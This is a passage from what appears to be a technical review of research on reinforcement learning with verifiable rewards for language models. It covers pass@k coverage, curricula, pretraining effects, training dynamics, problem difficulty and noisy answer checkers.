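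Chen and colleagues also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR. Chance can produce part of such a result. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2%, it fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would solve the problem 40% of the time without any training. Net changes in coverage avoid this bias because they count losses as well as gains.

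### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make unsolved problems solvable. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find those that the model solved rarely or never. They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems and trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

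Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of them. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, to 350, so the trained models must have failed 38 problems that their starting models had solved.

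Some of the gain may have come from shorter or better-formatted answers. One starting model, a version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 and 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem. These scores are implausibly low for a distilled reasoning model, so it probably lost many correct answers to the length limit or answer format.

The ordinary RLVR results varied more across models than the average suggests. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B, a larger gain than with the curriculum, but fell from 20.0% to 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every round of the curriculum added a teacher's reasoning, so its gains don't show what RLVR can do alone. They do suggest that a few well-chosen solutions can help reinforcement learning make progress when every rollout fails.

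### Coverage can move in both directions

Cheng and colleagues, who compared the sigmoid and log-linear laws on Qwen3-14B-Base, also measured that model's coverage with 1,024 answers per problem. The table shows the effect of training it with RLVR for 200 steps, either on mathematics problems alone or with some programming problems added.

| Benchmark | pass@1, base | pass@1, mathematics | pass@1024, base | pass@1024, mathematics | pass@1024, mathematics and code |
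|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

Mathematics training lowered coverage on MATH500 and AIME 2024 but raised it on AIME 2025. Each AIME change depends on two questions, and on three of those four, the model that solved the question was correct in only one to three of 1,024 samples. Neither AIME change is statistically significant. GPQA is multiple choice, so the base model reached 100% coverage mostly because its answers varied enough to include every option.

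The gain on BoxNet is harder to dismiss, since 17 more of the 100 problems became solvable even though the training contained only mathematics. The base model rarely solved BoxNet problems, which fits Nvidia's argument that coverage grows on tasks where a model starts out weak. BoxNet is also one of the puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead.

Success rates on some individual problems changed by far more than chance can explain. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on the same mathematics, and its correct answers on one BoxNet problem rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024. The failed plan they examined was already in the required format, so formatting did not cause that failure. Qwen often solved one CodeContests problem before it was trained on mathematics and code, with 375 correct answers, but never solved it afterwards because every program it wrote ran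 too slowly.

Accuracy can also fall while coverage rises, the opposite of the two-problem example. On BoxNet overall, Gemma's accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while the number of problems it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30.

Cheng and colleagues attribute these shifts to changes in which strategies a model prefers. They used a language model to classify the approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, and Qwen's average fell from 3.24 approaches per question to 2.66 after mathematics training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. A larger sample from the base model might have contained many of these approaches.

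### Changes inside a model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined a model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often link a feature to something recognisable in the text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that short RLVR runs strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around a formula.

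Adding these features directly to the untrained model's activations raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% under the training checker, which required answers in a set format. Actual RLVR raised it to 17.5%. Without the format requirement, the untrained model already scored 27.5% and the trained one only 30.8%, so much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in the required format.

The researchers then took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RLVR, when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right after it. Before RLVR, the model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts on average, so it could already solve these problems. But grade-school problems that a model gets right after a short training run are the least likely to require a new ability.

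The 2,000 extra training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on the score that ignores format, so better formatting does not explain the gain. One table labels the 30.0% as the base model's score, but the trained model had reached only 30.8% in the earlier test, so the gain is about ten points either way. The researchers did not measure pass@k after those steps, so it is unclear whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on ones it could already solve.

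### Implications for a second round

Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have established that ordinary RLVR on familiar mathematics and code mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and that it often somewhat reduces coverage. Their critics have established that these results are not inevitable, since coverage can rise on tasks where the starting model seldom succeeds, and changing which problems the model is updated on can prevent much of the loss. Neither side can settle whether a solution is new, because a starting model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

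If the first round of training has narrowed a model's answers, the lost answers should be harder to recover in a second round. In the two-problem example, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer to B before the first round, but only 1.6% afterwards. A second round with the same settings would rarely produce a correct answer to B to reinforce. With BroRL's 512 rollouts, the chance would be 40%, which may be one reason why larger groups helped the saturated ProRL model. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since none of these studies narrowed a model in one round and then measured its coverage over a separate second round.

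The closest evidence, from longer runs, is mixed. Coverage fell late in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, both of which repeated small sets of mathematics problems many times. Coverage held steady between the two ProRL versions, which used much broader training data. A second round of training on new and varied problems may therefore reduce coverage less than one that repeats the first round's problems.

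Even if RLVR adds no new abilities, accuracy can still rise a lot. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A heavily RL-trained model has probably closed more of that gap, but we can't tell how much is left from accuracy alone. Jaghouar and colleagues published only average scores for INTELLECT-2, so its coverage could have risen or fallen while its accuracy barely changed.

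## Experiments that control what the starting model knows

Repeated sampling can't establish what RLVR adds when the pretraining data is unknown. Several teams have therefore controlled the earlier training, usually with small networks and artificial problems. Their results are relevant to the INTELLECT-2 team's view that larger gains need a better base model.

### Arithmetic problems of known depth

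In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. To create each problem, a program draws a graph with arrows showing which quantities determine which others, then turns it into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. A problem's depth is the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and its context is the kind of story. The researchers could vary depth and context separately and knew how much of each the model had seen.

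An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which removes most of the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on AIME.

In the first experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the pretrained model could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges for the number of operations.

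On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of the range of problems used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which the model had not seen at any stage of its training. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. When the training problems were too easy (7 to 10 operations) or too hard (17 to 20), the reward soon levelled off.

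Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the edge of competence, meaning problems that the model usually fails but can solve if given many attempts. This could explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities in familiar mathematics while Nvidia's researchers saw some on unfamiliar puzzles. The edge moves as the model improves, so Zhang and colleagues recommend reselecting the problems periodically, much as RLVE does automatically.

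Better pretraining can raise the final score while shrinking the gain from RLVR. When the team put more of the deepest problems into pretraining, scores rose both before and after reinforcement learning, but beyond a certain point RLVR added less. The gain was largest, at over 22 points of pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, when the deepest problems made up 20% of pretraining.

### Exposure to a new context

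The second experiment tested whether RLVR could transfer a skill from one kind of story to another. The pretraining data included zoo problems of every depth from 2 to 20 operations, but only two-operation school problems, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. The reinforcement learning was the same each time, using an even mix of zoo and school problems of every depth.

With 0% or 0.1% exposure, RLVR failed to extend the model's skill to school problems, but with 1% exposure it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations.

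The 1% figure is not a general threshold. The team tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and the amount needed depends on what the examples contain. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered all depths, and the model improved substantially on them even when the reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

When the only school problems in pretraining were two-operation ones, making up 1% of the data, the model also needed to practise on school problems during RLVR. Including them as 1% or less of the RLVR data had little effect, but including them as 10% raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points. Performance on zoo problems held steady even when the RLVR data contained no zoo problems.

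### Mid-training and RLVR at equal compute

Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RLVR. Ordinary training takes about 6P arithmetic operations per token, where P is the number of parameters. GRPO takes about 10P: 2P to generate the token, 2P for the reference model in the KL penalty and 6P for the update. A rollout token therefore costs as much as 5/3 of a mid-training token, and the whole run costs

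T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

mid-training tokens, where N is the number of problems, r the rollouts per problem (six here) and L the length of each in tokens (2,048). By this formula, 100 steps of 1,024 problems cost as much as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

Mid-training and RLVR both used problems mostly at the edge of the model's competence. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8%. Spending 20% of the compute on RLVR and the rest on mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but the hardest problems benefited from spending 80% on RLVR.

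The advantage over RLVR alone has limits. With budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RLVR alone reached the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. The formula also counts every rollout at the maximum length, which overstates the compute RLVR uses if answers are shorter. Finally, mid-training shows the model worked solutions that RLVR would have to discover, so matching compute does not match the information each method provides.

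### Knowing the steps but not how to combine them

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that RLVR can fail to teach a model to combine basic operations it already knows, although the school problems suggest that knowing them is enough for RLVR to work. The task used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

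Qu fine-tuned three small models until they performed each operation separately almost perfectly. Some copies also received 100 or 300 examples that combined the two operations. All copies then went through the same 150 GRPO updates. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, before and after GRPO.

| Combined examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
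| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models never produced a full solution, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Before GRPO, Gemma did no better on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

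The same recipe therefore added between 0 and 68 points, depending on how often the starting model already succeeded. Gemma gained only three points after 300 examples because it was already at 96%, not because it was rigid.

### Primacy bias in digit classification

A starting model might also limit RLVR by retaining what it learned first, a tendency known as primacy bias. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They pretrained it on labelled images in which some digits were much more common than others. The share of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−β). The main comparison used β = 1.2, so the most common digit made up about 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%.

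They then trained the network with GRPO, rewarding correct classifications. One training set contained mostly the common digits, which were easy for the pretrained network. Another contained mostly the rare, hard ones, and a third had equal numbers of each digit.

Coverage shrank when training started from the pretrained network but not when it started from random weights. With the easy or the even set, the pretrained network mostly became more reliable on digits it had already learned. With the hard set, coverage rose at first, then fell because the network forgot the common digits. A more skewed pretraining set made the rare digits slower to learn and left more of the weights unchanged.

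Starting from random weights makes this a cleaner test than any available for a language model, which couldn't write a single correct solution from that start. But coverage means less when there are only ten possible answers. A network that guessed uniformly at random would find the right digit within 50 attempts more than 99% of the time. A fall in coverage therefore shows that the network has become confidently wrong about some images, which is only loosely like a language model losing a way of solving a mathematics problem.

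### The lazy regime

Nguyen and colleagues explain the slow learning of rare digits by what theorists call the lazy regime. In this regime, a trained network behaves almost like its starting version plus a linear correction:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the network's output for input x, θ₀ is the starting weights and θ is the trained weights. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. Learning new features would change these sensitivities. In the lazy regime they stay nearly constant, so training reuses the features the network already has.

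Lazy training works well if the existing features suit the new task. To measure this, researchers compute a similarity K between every pair of examples, which is high when the same weight changes affect both outputs. If y is the list of correct labels in numerical form, the alignment between the features and the task is

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ × ‖y‖²)

The alignment is high when examples with the same label also count as similar. In the digit experiment, more skewed pretraining lowered the alignment for the hard set, which is consistent with slower learning on that set.

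To test whether language models also train lazily, the team compared publicly released models with their linear approximations. The table gives the KL divergence between each model's predictions and its approximation's (zero if they are identical), and the share of weights that training left unchanged.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
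| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RLVR | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RLVR | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | RLVR | 0.052 | 79.3% |

The linear approximation is close for every RLVR model but useless for both SFT models. The models' internal features also changed much less under RLVR than under SFT. The share of unchanged weights separates the two methods less clearly, since one SFT run left nearly 70% of the weights unchanged.

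These measurements show that the models stayed close to their starting point during RLVR, but not that they were unable to move further. Any smooth function looks linear over a short enough distance, and RLVR usually takes small steps. When the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for longer on hard problems, the linear approximation began to break down, so RLVR does not necessarily stay in the lazy regime.

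### Hard problems and forgetting

For that longer run, Nguyen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH and discarded the problems it still never solved. They divided the rest by difficulty and trained separate copies of the original model on each group. Copies trained on easy groups improved quickly on their training problems, while those trained on hard groups barely improved on theirs. After 512 steps, the copies trained on hard groups had higher coverage on new problems than those trained on easy groups.

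| Pass@128 after training on | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage but hardly extended it. The team ran each configuration only once, so the gains of 1.1 and 0.2 points could easily be noise. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems lowered OlympiadBench coverage by 3.2 points, while training on all problems lowered it by 10.7. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that coverage losses come mainly from continued training on solved problems.

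When the team extended the hard-problem run to 2,048 steps, overall coverage fell because the model was forgetting easier problems. Pass@128 kept rising on the problems the starting model had never solved. Chance successes in a new round of attempts do not explain this steady rise, or why training on all problems helped less on those problems.

The zoo and school experiment found no such forgetting, perhaps because its RLVR stage was much shorter, with about 200,000 problems and two passes through the data. The MATH run repeated a subset of only 7,500 problems. Further training on a small, hard set may therefore cause a heavily RL-trained model to lose some of its abilities, and an average score would not show its progress on the new problems.

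### Weights that change in straight lines

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that RLVR stays on a narrow path. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value across successive checkpoints of DeepScaleR, which started from the same distilled model as ProRL. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, meaning that the line accounted for over 70% of the variation in each weight's value. For SFT, R² was typically around 0.4, roughly the average for a weight wandering at random.

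The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three reinforcement learning algorithms. It also appeared when the team trained a base model without SFT, raised the learning rate tenfold or changed the optimiser.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight lines to the noisy reward. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, some steps get the wrong credit. These errors largely cancel over many rollouts, leaving a steady push towards the most common features of successful answers. When the team added noise to SFT, the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, so noise explains only part of the pattern. They also derive the constant direction mathematically, but the proof assumes the lazy regime and so can't be evidence for it.

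If weights move in straight lines, it should be possible to predict later checkpoints without training them. The team projected the weights forward from two checkpoints:

W(t) = W(t₀) + [(t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀)] × [W(t₁) − W(t₀)]

Here W(t) is the set of weights at step t. Projecting the weights from steps 0 and 300 gave the best AIME 2024 score at about step 900, and projecting further made the model worse. The team then alternated 20 steps of real training with a projection of 100 steps. After 180 real steps, the model scored above 38% on AIME 2024, a score that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach.

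Much of what later training achieved in DeepScaleR came from moving the model further in a direction that the early steps had already set. That would help explain why the ProRL model gained little from more steps of the same recipe but improved with new problems. However, the team tested these projections only on DeepScaleR, and continuing in the same direction does not by itself imply small gains.

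### The same recipe on different starting models

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two starting models at a more realistic scale. It applies the recipe and problems from an earlier Nvidia model to a stronger starting model. Both starting models were versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and neither had been through RLVR. The weaker one was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The team made the stronger one with its own SFT on up to 2.2 million examples.

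| Benchmark | Weaker start | After RLVR | Gain | Stronger start | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 69.0 | +13.5 | 62.0 | 72.6 | +10.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.0 | 53.6 | +14.6 | 48.4 | 64.8 | +16.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37.6 | 51.8 | +14.2 | 48.8 | 57.2 | +8.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1 | 44.1 | +10.0 | 43.8 | 52.1 | +8.3 |

The stronger model finished ahead on every benchmark but gained less on three of the four. It still gained at least eight points on each, far more than QwQ-32B did in the INTELLECT-2 run, so a high starting score alone doesn't prevent large gains. In a separate comparison of two of the team's own SFT models, RLVR on mathematics alone narrowed the gap on AIME 2024 from 6.6 points to 1.6. Better SFT therefore raised the final result, but RLVR closed part of the gap.

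A model that scores higher after SFT can end up worse after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) that repeating a few SFT examples many times could raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score before RLVR but lower its score afterwards. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports cases where the stronger SFT checkpoint performed much worse than the weaker one after identical reinforcement learning.

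Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, examined a likely cause. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes. The two versions scored almost the same on MATH500, 15.2% and 15.8%, but policy entropy was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The 32-pass version gained much less from RLVR, and its weights moved less even though its gradient norms were larger. Gradient norms also grew when Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B, and this experiment shows that SFT alone can make a model hard to train.

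The gains from RLVR also depend on pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied RLVR to unfinished checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage did not improve. On harder problems, the mix of pretraining data affected the gains more than the model's size did, so differences in pretraining data may also have contributed to the larger model's higher ceiling in ScaleRL.

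### Whether earlier RLVR makes a model rigid

These experiments vary pretraining, mid-training or SFT and then apply RLVR, in most cases to a model that has not had it before. They therefore support the "better base model" explanation for INTELLECT-2 more directly than the claim that earlier RLVR makes a model harder to improve. If pretraining had fixed a model's behavior, the model would seem hard to change in its first round of RLVR as well as its second.

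The few studies that vary earlier reinforcement learning suggest instead that it can help later learning, though they are very small in scale. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game with two button presses. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards regardless of what it answered. When both then learned a new game, the first copy's expected reward improved by 4.0 points more than its twin's (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2). Copies with no reward training learned about as fast as the twins, so training with rewards that depended on its answers had made the model more adaptable. But the first stage lasted only 64 updates, compared with 3,000 steps for ProRL.

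*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to reason about the next token in ordinary text. After RLVR, this model scored higher than one that had first been given more standard pretraining on the same text. However, the standard pretraining had damaged the second model's reasoning, which accounts for part of the difference.

A direct test would be to save checkpoints from a long RLVR run and train each on the same new problems, chosen so that all the checkpoints start with similar success rates. The RLVE experiments come closest to this. Their starting models included a distilled model and two RLVR-trained versions of it, but Zeng and colleagues did not match the models' starting scores.

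## Training data: difficulty, wrong answers and leaked test problems

The INTELLECT-2 team also thought that better data might have brought larger gains. Better data could have problems of more suitable difficulty or richer structure, or more accurate answers. Test problems leaked into the training data can also make ordinary data look good. Researchers have varied each of these properties, mostly on models with no earlier RLVR.

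### Removing problems that are too easy or too hard

Before their main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model without earlier RLVR, on DeepScaleR, a public set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The training reward barely rose. When they kept only the problems that the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts, the reward rose clearly.

Problems that a model always or never solves give no signal and also limit how much the average reward can change, which explains part of this contrast. The filtered set started with an average of at most 50%, so the reward had plenty of room to rise. The trial compared reward curves rather than benchmark scores, so it shows that filtering left the model more to learn, but not that the learning helped on other problems.

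### Unlearnable problems

Some problems stay hard for a model even though it occasionally solves them during training. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, took three small models with no earlier RLVR and trained them on mathematics with GRPO and dynamic sampling. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. A hard problem was unlearnable if training produced at least one correct rollout but the final model still solved it less than 10% of the time. The table gives shares of the hard problems. The remaining hard problems did not behave consistently across three training runs.

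| Starting model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that these problems produce too few correct rollouts, by making every group of eight contain exactly one correct rollout, reusing old ones where necessary. The learnable problems improved more slowly, but the unlearnable ones still did not improve. Groups of 64 rollouts did not close the gap between the two sets, and neither did SFT on correct solutions. Raising the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty made no difference.

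For each problem, the team then calculated the gradient of the correct rollouts, which is the direction in which training on them would push the model's weights. The gradients of easy problems were similar to each other, so practice on one should help with others. The gradients of unlearnable problems were unlike those of the other groups and unlike each other.

GPT-5-mini also rated the reasoning behind the correct answers as worse. In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region. It described the region as a square, calculated an area of 256 and divided by eight, which happened to give the right answer of 32. Reinforcing such a solution teaches the model little that it can use on other problems.

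Extra practice on related problems did not help much. The team had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into smaller parts. The model learned the parts quickly but barely improved on the originals. Mid-training may work better, since two versions of Llama-3.2-3B with 20 billion tokens of mid-training had more similar gradients on hard problems. But that experiment did not test whether the problems became learnable.

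These results suggest that unlearnable problems could make further training harder, and that a filter based on success rates would miss some of them. As a model masters the learnable problems, the unlearnable ones probably make up a larger share of those it still sometimes fails. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and one success is enough for the problem to pass the filter that Jaghouar and colleagues used. When Chen and colleagues trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply as validation scores fell, so a late rise in reward can be a sign of overfitting. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how common unlearnable problems are for a model like QwQ-32B.

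### Easy problems that lead to hard ones

Training only on hard problems can also fail because the reward gives too little information about the individual steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved this for a simple task. The model receives the links of two separate chains of n points each, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point of that chain, and the reward depends only on its final answer.

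The theorem concerns a one-layer transformer that begins with a slight preference for moving forwards. Suppose a share c of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end. The model then learns to move forwards with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, in training time of order

n² / (cε²)

The model can then follow chains of any length in the task, including chains from starting points it never trained on. But if every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The positive result also requires that no training problems have intermediate length, although experiments suggest this condition is unnecessary.

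This is because an untrained model sometimes jumps to the wrong chain, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it has a 10% chance of jumping at each step. Over 50 steps, it avoids jumping only 0.5% of the time, so its reward is close to random and slightly improving its steps hardly changes the reward. Over two steps, it avoids jumping 81% of the time, so moving forwards clearly raises its reward. Once the model has learned to move forwards on short chains, the same rule works on long ones.

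Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of arithmetic equations. They tested it on problems of complexity 15, the highest level.

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| Even mix of 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last model did far better than the first, although it trained on no problems as hard as those in the test. Easy problems still helped when the team held the number of complexity levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget fixed, so greater variety does not explain the whole benefit. Training on very simple problems alone also failed.

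In the experiments where easy problems reduced coverage, the models could already solve them, whereas here the easy problems taught a procedure the model had not yet mastered. A heavily RL-trained model has probably mastered easy competition mathematics problems, so easy examples are more likely to help when further training introduces a new kind of task.

### Combining tasks

RLVE showed that training on more kinds of environment improves transfer, but each new environment takes work to build. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined existing environments instead. If one program produces a list of numbers and another takes such a list as input, the two can form a longer problem whose answer a computer can still check.

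The problems were built from 300 environments and contained up to 12 tasks each. In some, the model had to carry out a chain of operations in order or solve several unrelated tasks together. In others, it was given only the first input and the final output and had to work out the order of the operations, sometimes with irrelevant ones mixed in. The table gives average scores on benchmarks in code, mathematics, logic, instruction following and long documents.

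| Starting model | Before | Single tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

The first model was distilled and had no earlier RLVR, while the two Qwen3 models had already been through Alibaba's full post-training. On the 4B model, single tasks gave a higher training reward throughout, but the benchmark average soon peaked at about 50.5. With combined tasks, the reward rose more slowly, and the benchmark average was still improving when training ended after 200 steps. Training reward was therefore a misleading way to choose between the two data sets. INTELLECT-2's reward also rose while its benchmark scores hardly changed, and simple, uniform problems are one possible cause.

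The comparison somewhat favours combined tasks. Both runs used the same number of problems and training steps, but each combined problem contains at least two tasks, so the model practised more tasks and probably generated more tokens. On chains of operations, the model also earned partial credit for every step before its first mistake. A comparison at equal computing time would show how much of the benefit came from the combined structure itself. Xiang and colleagues also varied chain length from two to six tasks, but average scores ranged only from 50.7 to 51.2, too small a difference to identify a best length.

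### Wrong answers and faulty checkers

RLVR assumes that the checker is right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when it is not. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, and let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

a + (1 − a − b) × r

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant a and leaves the useful signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6, and if both are 50%, no signal remains. Random errors should therefore mostly slow learning as long as J is positive.

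Experiments have given conflicting results on how much errors reduce accuracy. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems and deliberately reversed some of the test results. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems after replacing the reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a data set for translating questions into database queries, and trained five larger models on the original and corrected versions.

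| Experiment | Error | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Every result reversed in 20% of groups | Less than 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Every result reversed in 30% of groups | 2 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of rollouts or single test results reversed | 3 to 5 |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of reference answers wrong | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | All reference answers wrong | 9.8 |
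| Zhu and Kang | 62% of database examples faulty | 5.7 to 12.1 |

The Python results come from only 90 test problems. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible.

Reversing all the rewards in a group does little harm because it only changes the sign of every advantage. If 20% of groups are reversed, the model still gets four good updates for each bad one. Reversing the rewards of individual rollouts is worse because it distorts the comparisons within a group. If all 16 answers in a group are correct and the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets a large negative advantage, when the group should have produced no update.

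This could matter a lot for heavily RL-trained models, which solve many problems on every attempt. If a checker independently rejected 10% of correct answers, about 81% of the groups of all-correct attempts would contain at least one false rejection. Dynamic sampling would keep these groups and discard the ones the checker had judged correctly. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on particular problems.

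Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, mainly because of unexpected wording or notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that this problem worsens as the model being trained gets stronger. *TinyV* (2025) added a small language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. False rejections may therefore contribute to some plateaus, although these studies did not test that on a heavily RL-trained model.

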